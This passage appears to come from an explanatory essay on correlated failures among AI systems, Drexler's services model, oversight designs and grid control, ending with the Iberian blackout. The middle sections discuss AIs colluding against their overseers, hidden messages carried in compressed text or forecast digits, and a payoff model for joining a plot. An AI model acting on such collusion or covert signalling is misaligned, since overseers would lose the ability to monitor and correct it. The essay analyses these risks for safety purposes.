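*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) points out that the same difficulty affects most measurements of monoculture. To say that models agree "too much", researchers need a baseline for how much independent models would agree. Random choice among the wrong answers is a poor baseline if some wrong answers are more tempting than others, because independent models would then tend to make the same mistakes, just as two good students who had never met would fall for the same trick question.

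Jo and colleagues reanalysed two collections of answers that Kim and colleagues had used. They assigned each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and used these to predict how often models would be right or wrong together if they had nothing else in common. Against this baseline, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. By this measure, models seemed similar largely because they all succeeded on easy questions and failed on hard ones.

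But the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so any mistake the models shared made the question look hard. As a result, the excess agreement almost disappeared when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. The weak result could therefore mean that there is little monoculture, or that nearly all the models belong to one. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell which from their data. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

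This dispute matters less to a power company than it seems to. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula measures shared difficulty. If a storm defeats both AIs, the company loses both, whether the cause is similar training or a storm that would defeat anyone. Knight and Leveson took the same view in 1986, when they counted joint failures without first asking what had caused them.

The cause does matter when the company decides how to respond. If the two AIs have similar blind spots, replacing one with a different model should help. If the storm is hard for every available model, a replacement wouldn't help, and the company would need better sensors, spare capacity or an engineer on duty.

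### What makes two specialists different

Two specialist systems may differ in their data, base model or supplier, or only in their instructions. If a hydroelectric assistant and a solar assistant use the same model with different instructions, they won't make identical mistakes, because they will receive different questions. But an outage at the model's supplier stops both, a faulty model update affects both, and an attacker who finds a way past one set of instructions can try it on the other. For these failures, the chance that both systems fail is close to the chance that one does, so the utility gains little protection from having two.

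Buying from two suppliers removes some common causes of failure, such as an outage at a single company, but does less to prevent both systems from making the same mistakes. In the first collection that Kim and colleagues studied, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. In the second collection it added about seven, and sharing an underlying design added about eight more. This is likely because suppliers train their models on much of the same public text, as Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*.

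Models from different suppliers can also be more closely connected than customers realise. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A customer who bought both for variety would probably have had no reason to suspect that they were almost interchangeable.

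Using different base models helps if the models work differently, but customers cannot judge this from how the answers read. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to tell. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the text with ordinary software. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, the answers share patterns. The researchers corrected for how often each character occurred, so that the result reflected the order of the text.

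They then compared this measure with the models' mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions. Their baseline used the other models' mistakes to allow for tempting wrong answers, which partly meets the objection about question difficulty. Pairs with less similar patterns shared fewer mistakes on all ten sets. The average correlation between difference in patterns and shared mistakes was −0.22, after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The excess of shared mistakes was about half as large in the most different group of pairs as in the most similar group. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared mistakes.

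The relationship is modest and comes from tests of plain question-answering, in which the models had no tools or machines to control. It doesn't prove that choosing models by this measure would reduce joint failures. But it suggests that differences between models can matter, and that even quite different language models make some of the same mistakes.

Systems can differ more in their training data, and specialised systems can take advantage of this more easily than general ones. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish two reasons why a trained model might get a particular case wrong. Training usually involves random choices, and these may have turned out badly, in which case training again on the same data can produce a model that gets the case right. Or the data may lack anything that would teach a model to handle the case, and then every model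 trained on them is likely to fail.

If each model learns from a separate sample, the chance that all of them get a given case wrong falls quickly as models are added. If each model has a 10% chance of getting the case wrong, the chance that all do is 1% for two models and 0.1% for three. The failures are independent only for a given case, as in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, so cases that are hard to learn from any sample will still produce joint failures.

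A river forecaster and a solar forecaster learn from different measurements, and neither needs a language model, so most of their everyday errors should be unrelated. But if their records cover the same 50 years, both may lack an example of the same rare event. Suppose a certain combination of heat and drought occurs in one year out of 50, independently of other years. The chance that 50 years of records contain no example is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 228 years of records.

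Using different methods can prevent some shared failures that using different data would not. Littlewood and Miller found that building programs by diverse methods makes simultaneous failure less likely. Similarly, Ghanem writes that in software security, conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs don't share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover. At a dam, a learned forecaster could work alongside a simulation based on the physics of snowmelt and rainfall. The simulation doesn't need past data on a particular flood, though its assumptions about the ground may be wrong, or it may receive the same bad rain gauge reading as the forecaster.

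These differences affect how likely two systems are to fail independently, but whether they do depends on the particular pair. Ghanem proposes measuring independence for an AI that writes software and another that checks it, by dividing the rate at which faults get past both by the rate expected if they failed independently. A utility could do the same for two controllers by running both through the same simulated mix of ordinary and difficult hours. A ratio of 1 would mean the systems fail independently. In the earlier example, the ratio is 8.4 for systems that are likely to fail in the same situations and about 0.18 for systems that are likely to fail in different ones.

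Such a test works at the failure rates in the example, but it cannot work for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli make this argument about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If each controller failed once in 10,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 11,000 years. The utility could speed up the test by simulating more of the difficult hours, but it could simulate only those its engineers had thought of.

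## Whether specialised systems together act as a general one

Systems that fail separately can still act as a general system if something combines their work. With a hydroelectric AI and a solar AI, this could happen in three ways. A coordinator, which might be a person, a program or another AI, could assign tasks to both. The two could exchange information or services directly, without a coordinator. Or they could collude against the people responsible for them. A coordinator is the most likely, because companies have good reasons to build one.

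### General ability from narrow services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes how narrow AI could become general without anyone building a single general agent. Drexler called this model *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS). A service is a task that AI does for someone within limits on time and resources, such as translating a letter. The services become comprehensive as they come close to doing everything people might want from AI, better than the best human experts could.

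Any fixed list of services would leave gaps, because people keep thinking of new tasks. Drexler fills the gaps by adding a service that develops new services. If a utility with a river forecaster and a solar forecaster built a tidal power station, it could use the development service to get a tidal forecaster. One AI would collect the engineers' requirements, another would suggest designs, and others would train the forecaster, test it and monitor it in use. The finished forecaster would predict tides and contain none of the systems that built it.

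Drexler expects this because AI research is made up of human tasks, so if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate AI research too. Each improvement then speeds up the next, but no system has to rewrite itself. He contrasts this with an older picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent makes itself more intelligent and pursues its own goals. In a 2018 talk with the same title, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". Agents such as self-driving cars would be among the products of this system, but no agent would need to run it.

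Drexler's model is partly an argument for specialisation. Developers can test a stable component before anyone relies on it, replace it with a competitor's version or use another AI to look for its faults. This is much harder with the parts of a single agent that keeps changing itself. Drexler also thinks a component can have broad knowledge and still be safe. A translation system, for example, may know a great deal of chemistry and history, but it only translates text.

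If the same model worked, its services together could, by design, do whatever a general AI could do, so it would be false that separate systems do not combine to match a general one. Drexler accepts this. A complete set of services would include one that gave users a single, seamless way to reach all the others, and one that could build a dangerous AGI. Any safety would therefore have to come from how people organised and controlled the services.

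### How a coordinator combines specialists

A simple coordinator needs very little skill of its own. A language model that plays chess badly can send each position to Stockfish, a specialised chess program, and repeat the move it returns. The combination beats any human player, although neither part has improved. Developers can add a calculator, an image generator and a river forecaster in the same way, and users will still see one assistant.

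With thousands of specialists, the coordinator needs a quick way to find the right one. Drexler suggests describing every request and every service by a *vector*, a list of numbers, so that similar items have similar vectors. A common measure of similarity is

similarity = (**q** · **s**) / (|**q**| |**s**|)

where **q** is the request and **s** the service. The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for the lengths of the two vectors. A result of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

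Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers, but this example uses three, which stand for water, sunshine and law. The river forecaster is (1, 0, 0) and the solar forecaster is (0, 1, 0). A question about the two sources' combined output this evening might be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its similarity is 0.6 to the river forecaster and 0.8 to the solar forecaster, so the coordinator would consult both. A question about a water licence might be (0.1, 0, 0.995), which is close to neither. The coordinator would pass it to the development service, and the answer would take longer because that service would first have to build a legal specialist. Parts of this already work on a large scale. Drexler cites the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which uses a similar method to recommend products from a collection of billions.

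Drexler compares AI services to tiles. Many small tiles can cover as much floor as a few large ones, so a collection of services can be general even if each one is narrow. Companies work the same way, since no single employee of a chemical firm needs to know organic chemistry as well as accounting and mechanical engineering. Specialisation can also develop inside a single model. Drexler describes a Google translation system with thousands of small networks. One component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of these networks, which started with the same design but specialised in different features of language during training.

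How dangerous the combination is depends largely on the coordinator. A coordinator that only matches requests to services does no planning. One that divides a large goal into tasks, chooses specialists, checks their results and tries again is an agent, and the specialists are its tools. It need not be the most capable part of the system. If it has poor judgement and excellent tools, it could do a lot of damage before anyone stopped it.

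The specialists remain limited in this arrangement. Even a malicious chess program could output only moves, and a river forecasting system has no information that would help it collude with other systems. Dividing the work therefore limits the effects of a fault in one specialist, but a fault in the coordinator can affect everything the specialists do. The risk is greater if the coordinator is allowed to alter the specialists or order new ones, because it can then add any ability it lacks. A utility could forbid this and require an engineer to approve each new specialist, which would at least keep the list of abilities finite.

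### Objections to the services model

Drexler himself says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. When someone at his talk asked at what point a service becomes an agent, he answered that nobody has a sharp definition. He would call a system an agent if it is best understood as pursuing goals, planning and interacting with the world. By that standard many useful services are agents, so a company could move from a safe arrangement to an unsafe one by small steps that each seemed reasonable.

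Good services would also make it easier to build a single powerful agent. Many people want to create AGI, and Drexler expects them to succeed unless someone prevents it. He hopes that very capable services will come first, and that people will use them to defend against dangerous agents and to make agents safer. The design does not guarantee that the services will come first or that people will use them this way.

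Interactions among services might produce goal-like behaviour that nobody intended. Drexler calls for further study of this and describes some mild forms. People keep software that works and scrap software that does not, so surviving systems tend to be those that avoid disruption. Services that customers value bring in money, which pays for more computers. He calls these tendencies *tropisms*, the word for a plant's growth towards light, and warns against treating them as the will of a single agent. The warning is fair, but such tendencies can do harm without any will. A set of profitable services could use more and more electricity and water even if no system in it had the goal of acquiring more of either.

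Someone at the talk also asked whether a system that combined general learning with wide competence would be more useful than separate services. Drexler replied that he did not think it made sense to train one system on everything. He could not see what single objective would teach it organic chemistry, ancient Greek and how to control a tennis-playing robot. Training language models to predict the next fragment of text has since taught them at least the first two.

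### What language models changed

In 2023 Drexler revisited his report in light of language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He also accepted that language models had significantly weakened his argument that putting every ability into a single system makes it needlessly complex.

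He still thought that the services model described how people use AI. Companies fine-tune or instruct general models to do particular jobs, and general ability makes it easy for a model to fill a specialised role. But a model given a narrow role keeps its other abilities, so the role limits it much less than lacking those abilities would. The revised services model therefore keeps the division of labour but loses much of what would have made each system safe by itself.

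The agents of 2025 and 2026 support some of Drexler's forecast. Companies sell AI as services, AI increasingly helps to develop AI, and agents call on other programs to search, calculate and run code. The coding agents in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment are typical, since each was a general language model using a set of tools for one narrow job. But the part that plans is usually a general model, and the same model often fills several roles. Drexler was largely right about how people would organise AI, but he expected general ability to come mainly from combining narrow parts, and so far it hasn't. He also argued that general agents offered no compelling practical value, but companies have found them valuable enough to build.

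### Separating proposing, choosing and acting

If the parts are general, dividing AI by function can still limit what each part does. Drexler calls his design for this an *open agency*, as opposed to a single agent that makes plans internally and then carries them out. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), his later restatement, divides a large project into four kinds of work:

1. Several AIs compete to propose plans and to criticise them.
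2. People choose a plan, with advice from AIs that compete to find problems and explain the options.
3. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline.
4. Other AIs monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan.

A utility replacing a dam's turbines, for example, might ask three models for plans. A critic might notice that one plan closes the dam during the flood season. The manager would choose another plan, and separate agents would order the parts and book the contractors. An auditing AI would compare the invoices with the budget.

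The design makes it hard for one AI to invent a harmful plan and carry it out unseen. The proposer has to write the plan in enough detail for other systems to follow, so people and critics can also read it and reject it if it is badly explained. People can also ask for a different plan without having to persuade an agent to give up its old goal.

This arrangement assumes that the critics are good enough to find a harm hidden in the details, and that they do not collude with the proposers. Even without collusion, they may miss a fault because language models often make the same mistakes. The agents in the third step must do only what the plan specifies. Drexler stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so every role could go to a highly capable general model. In that case, safety comes entirely from permissions and checks.

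Separating the roles also takes time. Drexler thinks it suits projects such as building a factory. For narrow tasks that need quick decisions, such as driving, he thinks a single agent may be better and quite safe. He expects people to keep making the important choices even under competitive pressure, because strategic decisions usually allow enough time to compare options. But the design does not prevent misuse by the people who choose, since an owner who wants to cause harm can ask for harmful plans and approve the best one.

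### A predictor that checks an agent's actions

Bengio and colleagues divide the work differently. They would let an agent both plan and act, but have Scientist AI, their proposed predictor with broad knowledge and no goals, examine each action first. The predictor would estimate how likely the action was to cause harm, and the system would block it if

P(harm | action, situation) > limit

The left-hand side is the probability of harm, given the action and all the information the predictor has about the situation. At a dam, for example, an agent might propose opening two gates. If the predictor put the chance of flooding the town at one in 50 and the limit was one in 10,000, the gates would stay shut.

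This check would stop a foreseeably harmful action whether the cause was a bad goal, a mistake or an intruder's instruction, so it does not depend on finding out the agent's goals. It could also work much faster than a human manager, so it suits some of the tasks for which an open agency is too slow.

The predictor must have no goals, or it might approve a harmful action that served one of them. It must understand the effects of an action about as well as the agent does, since an agent that understands more could find a harmful action that looks safe to the predictor. Someone must define harm. The agent must also be unable to act without the predictor's approval, which again depends on the agent's affordances.

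The limit must also be lower when agents take more actions. Suppose the limit is a one in 10,000 chance of harm per action, and an agent takes 1,000 actions a year that each just meet it, with independent risks. The chance of at least one harmful result is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5% a year. With 20 such agents it would be about 86%. Actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together, so the predictor would need information about what all the agents were doing.

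The checker in this design needs broad knowledge, because a predictor that modelled only rivers would approve an action that kept the town dry by falsifying the accounts. Bengio and colleagues therefore give the broadest knowledge to the part with the least ability to act, which is nearly the reverse of dividing AI by domain. The two designs are compatible, and a predictor without goals would make a good critic in an open agency.

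### Working together without a coordinator

AI systems might also combine because each benefits from exchanging information or dividing up work. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considers a group of AIs that cooperate much as people do. He points out that the threat to chimpanzees came from millions of people who took over the world together by building on what others had learned, not from one human intelligent enough to do it alone. Tests of each AI alone could miss an ability that only the group has.

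Ngo distinguishes this *collective AGI* from the modules of a single AGI, which learn together from one objective, and from Drexler's services, which learn different tasks and each fill a separate role. The members of a collective AGI are fairly similar to one another. Each is generally intelligent and can take on a new role, and they may have large-scale goals of their own.

He then compares a collective with a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work. The collective might be easier for people to understand, because its members would need a common language and its designers could limit how much the members sent one another. Donald Hobson argued in a comment on the essay that such limits would give the AIs a reason to compress their messages, and a well-compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress it.

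A collective would be easier to reorganise than the inside of one model, but its members could reorganise it too. It might also be harder to correct, because if 100 AIs work on a project and it goes badly, the developers may not know which of them to retrain. Different goals might make the group less single-minded than one agent, but competition within the group could also make it more dangerous, as competition between companies has made people more dangerous to chimpanzees. Ngo thinks that how developers train the members matters most, and he does not conclude that either arrangement is safer in general.

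His argument applies to a hydroelectric assistant and a solar assistant built on general language models. A river forecaster and a cloud forecaster that exchange numbers would not be a collective in his sense, because neither could take over the other's work or find a new use for the partnership. They could still cause trouble together, as in the experiment with a scarce shared resource, where agents produced a dangerous overload even though each decided independently.

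### Whether AI systems would collude

Collusion matters most where AIs are supposed to check one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that having many AIs does not help much if none of them cares about people. A thousand AIs might each want something slightly different, and human survival might be useful for none of those goals. If one AI in ten cared about people in the right way, those AIs might bargain for a share of the future on humanity's behalf, but Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are nowhere near that success rate.

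*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* predicts that AIs intelligent enough to matter would probably collude. It compares the situation to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by keeping them divided and paying informers from a treasure chest, which works only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. An AI that monitors other AIs must be intelligent enough to see through their tricks, but not so intelligent that people need to fear it too. The danger would be greatest if the AIs were helping people build a trustworthy superintelligence. Completing it would end the other AIs' chance of gaining power, so they would have the most reason to collude just before then.

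Drexler's reply is that collusion needs particular conditions and that designers can remove them. He listed these in 2019, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* added limits on communication:

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| The plot works even if some refuse to join | The plot fails if any one refuses |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
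| Any AI can contact any other | Messages pass through a few limited channels |
| Repeated dealings, in which AIs can see what others did | Single decisions that few others can see |
| Every AI knows all this about the others | AIs know little about one another's situation |

He adds that the right-hand column is mostly good engineering anyway. A company that wants reliable answers will ask several different systems, have independent critics look for errors and give each system only the information it needs. It can also use the same unchanged copy of a model for every question, so that the model keeps no memory of earlier interactions.

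A simple model shows why the two sides reach opposite conclusions. Suppose *n* AIs could join a plot that fails if any of them reports it, and each reports with probability *r*, independently of the rest. For an AI that joins, the chance that all the others do too is

*p* = (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹

Let *G* be what it gains if the plot succeeds, *L* what it loses if someone exposes the plot, and *R* the reward for reporting. Joining is worthwhile if

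*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *R*

If *r* is 20% and *L* and *R* are both 1, then with ten AIs *p* is about 13%, so joining the plot is worthwhile only if *G* is more than about 14. With 30 AIs, *p* is about 0.15%, and *G* has to be more than about 1,300. These invented figures favour Drexler's view, since the *G* needed to make joining worthwhile rises quickly as AIs are added.

But Yudkowsky and Soares expect *G* to be enormous, because control of the future would be worth far more to such an AI than any reward people could offer. The probability *r* also depends on what the AIs expect of one another. If every AI expects all the others to join, *p* is 1, and joining is the better choice whenever *G* is greater than *R*, however many AIs there are. If every AI expects someone to report, reporting is the better choice for each. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so the result depends on how well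 the AIs can predict or inform one another. Copies of one model could probably predict each other well because they reason alike, so the industry's reliance on a few general models weakens Drexler's case.

Drexler allows for the sake of argument that each AI might have bad goals, so the dispute here is over whether people could stop the AIs from plotting together. He assumes that people can control what information reaches each AI, both in training and in use. He also responds to people who imagine a superintelligence working out from tiny clues that others like it exist, and then cooperating with them unseen. Drexler argues that it would also work out that there are AIs unlike it, some with the job of catching it, and would see that a plot was too risky. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could keep these controls secure against AIs much more intelligent than themselves, especially at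 the first attempt. They note that AIs can already send each other secret messages, even when developers have trained them separately.

Drexler's assumption holds for some of today's systems but not others. Engineers can control everything that a river-forecasting system receives, but much less of what an agent with web access reads. No experiment can yet show whether the assumption holds for superintelligent AI. Drexler's conditions are a sensible guide for systems that people can still test and understand, but they give only weak grounds for confidence about systems too advanced for that.

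Using AIs to monitor each other also makes them less specialised. An AI that looks for deception needs knowledge that a dam controller doesn't, such as how other AIs reason and how they might mislead someone. It would need the same knowledge to deceive people itself. A utility whose hydroelectric and solar forecasters are truly narrow can avoid this, because neither forecaster contains any information about the other and ordinary software can check their numbers. If the utility uses general language models as assistants instead, it could choose models from different developers, erase their memory between tasks and let them exchange only forecasts in a fixed format. This would leave little room for hidden messages, though even the last digit of a forecast could carry one.

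## Separate AI controllers for hydroelectric and solar plants

A hydroelectric AI and a solar AI can affect each other without exchanging messages, because their plants feed the same grid. A grid stores almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. In Europe the current alternates at 50 cycles a second, and large generators turn in step with it. If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls below 50 hertz (Hz), while excess supply raises it. If the frequency moves too far from 50 Hz, equipment disconnects to prevent damage.

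A solar farm's output can drop within minutes when clouds arrive. Reservoir plants can quickly let more water through their turbines, so grid operators often use them to make up for lost solar power. If clouds cut a solar farm's output by 40 megawatts (MW) in five minutes, a dam covering the loss would have to raise its output by 8 MW a minute. The dam in the earlier flood example generates about half a megawatt from each cubic metre of water a second, so to cover the full 40 MW it would have to send about 75 more cubic metres a second down the river. An error in the solar forecast can therefore change a river's flow almost immediately.

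Hydroelectric plants can also store surplus solar power by pumping water uphill for later use. Shortly after noon on 28 April 2025, solar panels in Spain and Portugal were producing 20.1 gigawatts (GW) and demand was 30.7 GW, according to preliminary figures from EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute. Hydroelectric plants were using 5 GW to pump water.

### Advising an operator and controlling a plant

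Much of the AI at dams and solar farms forecasts, schedules or looks for faults, and leaves the decision to a person. The digital twin of the Alder Dam combines past data, maintenance records and live sensor readings. Operators can change a turbine setting or the water level in this replica and see the result before changing the plant itself. The twin can also predict which parts will need repair. In July 2024, EE Power described AI for solar farms that times battery charging, predicts battery condition and improves the efficiency of inverters, which convert the panels' direct current for the grid. Amazon was then using its own AI at ten solar farms in Arizona and California.

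Other AI controls equipment directly. *AI and Critical Systems*, an older article by Laplante, Milojicic and colleagues, calls this a "closed loop" because the AI's output moves machinery and sensors report the result back to the AI. It also proposes that an AI that cannot reach a reliable decision should consult other AIs. That might prevent some failures, but it would connect systems that a utility had deliberately kept apart.

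The US Department of Energy advises that grid experts should check an AI's findings against physical data and make any changes themselves. People can do this for tomorrow's water release schedule, but not for a correction that the grid needs within a second, so automatic controllers, with or without AI, handle the fastest tasks. Even on slower tasks, if two control rooms nearly always accept their AIs' recommendations, the plants will behave much as if the AIs controlled them.

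### Two controllers and one imbalance

Suppose that demand exceeds supply by 100 MW. One AI runs a dam and another runs a solar farm with a large battery. Both measure the shortfall, but neither has any information about the other. At each step, each AI changes its plant's output by a fraction *k* of the imbalance. If *x* is the imbalance now, the next one is

*x*′ = *x* − *k*₁*x* − *k*₂*x* = (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*x*

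The imbalance shrinks only if the number in brackets is between −1 and 1, so the two fractions must add up to more than 0 and less than 2.

An engineer might set *k* at 1.2 in case the plant delivers less than the controller orders. When the plant delivers the full amount, a single controller overshoots slightly and then settles. Negative numbers in the table mean too much supply.

| Controllers | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
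|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, *k* = 1.2 | 100 | −20 | 4 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Two, *k* = 1.2 each | 100 | −140 | 196 | −274 | 384 |
| Two, *k* = 1 each | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Two, *k* = 0.5 each | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two, *k* = 0.5 each, one out of service | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

With *k* at 1.2, the two controllers add 240 MW to cover a shortfall of 100 MW, and each further correction makes the imbalance worse. Each controller would pass any test run on it alone. Even if each could clear the whole imbalance in one step by itself, the two together would swing indefinitely.

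One AI running both plants could avoid this by accounting for both corrections. Dividing control between two AIs creates the fault, and the formula for joint failures does not cover it because each controller's action changes the situation the other faces.

The controllers can solve this problem by agreeing on what share of the imbalance each will correct. If each corrects half, they clear the imbalance in one step, and if one stops working, the other still halves it at each step. But someone has to revise the shares when the grid changes. If two more plants joined and every controller corrected half (*k* = 0.5), the imbalance would swing between 100 and −100, and a fifth plant would make it grow.

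A common coordinator could revise the shares continuously. It would measure the imbalance for both plants and set each plant's contribution, perhaps using more water when the reservoir was full and more battery power when it was low. If the coordinator stopped, both plants would stop correcting, and if it miscalculated, both would act on the mistake. The utility would again depend on a single system, despite having divided its AI by energy source. It could reduce this risk by having each plant return to a fixed share whenever the coordinator's instructions stopped arriving, but this would not help if the instructions were wrong.

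Real grids have protections that the example leaves out. Engineers set in advance how much each generator responds to changes in frequency, and generators may change their output only at a limited rate. Operators also keep *spinning reserves*, plants that run below full power so that they can quickly produce more. As a last resort, automatic equipment disconnects customers. The example therefore shows how two controllers that are each sound on their own can work badly together, but it is not evidence that any particular grid would fail.

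### How AI changes the structure of risk

*Organising AI for safety* (Gazos, Kahn and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of problem in microgrids, small local grids that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. It considers only AI that does a narrow set of tasks, so the risks it identifies do not depend on the AI being general-purpose.

They start from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that we should expect accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a *complex* system, parts interact in ways that people do not expect or cannot immediately understand. In a *tightly coupled* system, each event follows quickly from the last, so there is little time to intervene. Power grids are one of Perrow's main examples of tight coupling.

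AI can loosen the coupling between a grid's controllers while making the grid more complex. A better demand forecast gives the other controllers time to prepare. But the forecasting AI is also one more part that interacts with the rest, and grid operators may not understand how it turns its inputs into outputs. A utility could therefore have fewer ordinary emergencies but find the remaining ones harder to understand.

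Experienced operators sometimes respond to a surprise by combining old routines in a new way, but Gazos and colleagues argue that AI controllers cannot produce truly new actions, because they rely on the history in their training data. Engineers can train them on extreme cases, but retraining can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses what it learned from earlier data. For example, a solar controller retrained after a utility replaced its panels might lose its ability to handle heavy smoke.

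Perrow thought that complex systems need local control and tightly coupled ones need central control. A grid is both, so by his reasoning it has conflicting needs. Later research on organisations with good safety records suggests a compromise in which local staff detect and respond to hazards while a central team coordinates. Microgrids can follow the same pattern. Their fastest controllers act in less than a second using only local measurements, a central controller manages the whole microgrid over periods of up to an hour, and a third level deals with the main grid over longer periods. The fastest controllers can therefore keep working if the central one fails.

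Gazos and colleagues drew on published designs, most of which had not gone beyond simulations and experiments. Their search ended in July 2022. They identified ways in which AI could make a grid more vulnerable but did not measure how often accidents result. Their work gives a utility good reasons to study the connections between its AIs, but the utility cannot use it to determine whether two controllers are safer than one.

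### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators conducted the official investigation, and ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the *Expert Panel Final Report* in March 2026. None of the causes the report lists involves AI, and Enlit World reported that the Spanish government's separate inquiry ruled out a cyberattack. The blackout is still evidence of how trouble at one kind of power plant can reach the others.

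The trouble began with voltage, not with a shortage of electricity. Grid operators control voltage partly through *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. A power plant that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. Spanish rules treated energy sources differently. Solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output:

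*Q* = *cP*

where *Q* is the reactive power absorbed, *P* is the plant's output and *c* is a constant. Large hydroelectric, gas, coal and nuclear plants had to respond to the voltage itself, roughly as

*Q* = *K*(*V* − *V*₀)

where *V* is the voltage, *V*₀ is the target and *K* sets the strength of the response. When a solar farm reduced its output under the first rule, it also absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose. Plants under the second rule should have compensated, but several large generators did not absorb as much as the rules required.

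The margin for error was also small. Spain allowed the voltage on its main lines to reach 435 kilovolts (kV), and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the protective equipment incorrectly.

Half an hour before the collapse, voltage and power began to swing across the grid. REE's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's account, traces the first swings to a possible control fault at one solar plant producing about 250 MW. Operators damped the swings by connecting more lines and reducing exports, but both measures raised the voltage. To reduce output, the balancing system accepted the cheapest offers regardless of where the plants were on the grid. Most of the reductions came from solar plants in the south, where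 they raised the voltage more than they would have elsewhere. A coordinator can therefore balance total supply correctly and still worsen another problem, such as high voltage.

In the last minute, the failures followed one another quickly:

1. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected solar and wind plants producing 355 MW. They had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again.
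2. At 12:33:16, solar plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected.
3. Over the next two seconds, solar and wind plants in several regions disconnected, removing another 928 MW.
4. The frequency fell, and automatic equipment switched off hydroelectric pumps and then customers to save power. According to REE, this raised the voltage further.
5. Gas and nuclear plants shut down, and at 12:33:24 the whole system collapsed.

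Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that the automatic defences worked as intended but were designed mainly for shortages of power. Operators also had devices that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to connect these by hand, and the grid collapsed only 27 seconds after the first large disconnection.

The four nuclear reactors running in Spain shut down automatically when the grid's frequency dropped, according to the *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) by CSN, the country's nuclear regulator. The reactors' only connection to the solar plants was the shared grid. Differences between energy sources did help with the recovery. Hydroelectric plants that could start without outside power supplied small separate areas, and operators gradually added gas plants and customers, then joined the areas together. This was difficult, and operators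 often had to repeat steps. The nuclear sites waited between 5 and 15 hours for outside power.

Accounts of the blackout differ in emphasis, partly because the organisations behind them have different interests. REE stresses the generators' failure to control voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, points to more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. EPRI also asks why the operators, who had been considering gas plants that needed at least 90 minutes to start, did not use hydroelectric plants to calm the swings. Voltage control is central to both accounts.

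*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, notes that solar and wind plants can help control voltage, but Spain had not required them to do so. Large blackouts occur once or twice a year somewhere in the world, on grids that depend on all kinds of energy, so it would be wrong to conclude that solar power makes a grid fail.

When separate AIs control the plants, the order of failures matters more than the energy source. A solar AI that disconnected its plant to protect the equipment might be doing what its owner wanted, but it would pass the excess voltage on to the next plant. Separating its software and data from those of a hydroelectric AI would not prevent this.

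### Mathematical guarantees

David Dalrymple, who directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, argues for using narrow AI in grids. Dalrymple (2025) writes in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* that AI could spot signs of trouble within milliseconds and make better use of batteries. It could also reduce the cost of running the grid cautiously, as Britain's grid operator spends over £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand.

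He thinks testing alone cannot make such AI safe enough, partly because correcting one fault may cause another. For example, if an AI shuts down a power plant when demand is high, engineers might forbid such shutdowns, and the AI would then be unable to stop a plant that was on fire. He takes nuclear power as one model because its standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below one in 10,000 per year.

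His alternative has four steps:

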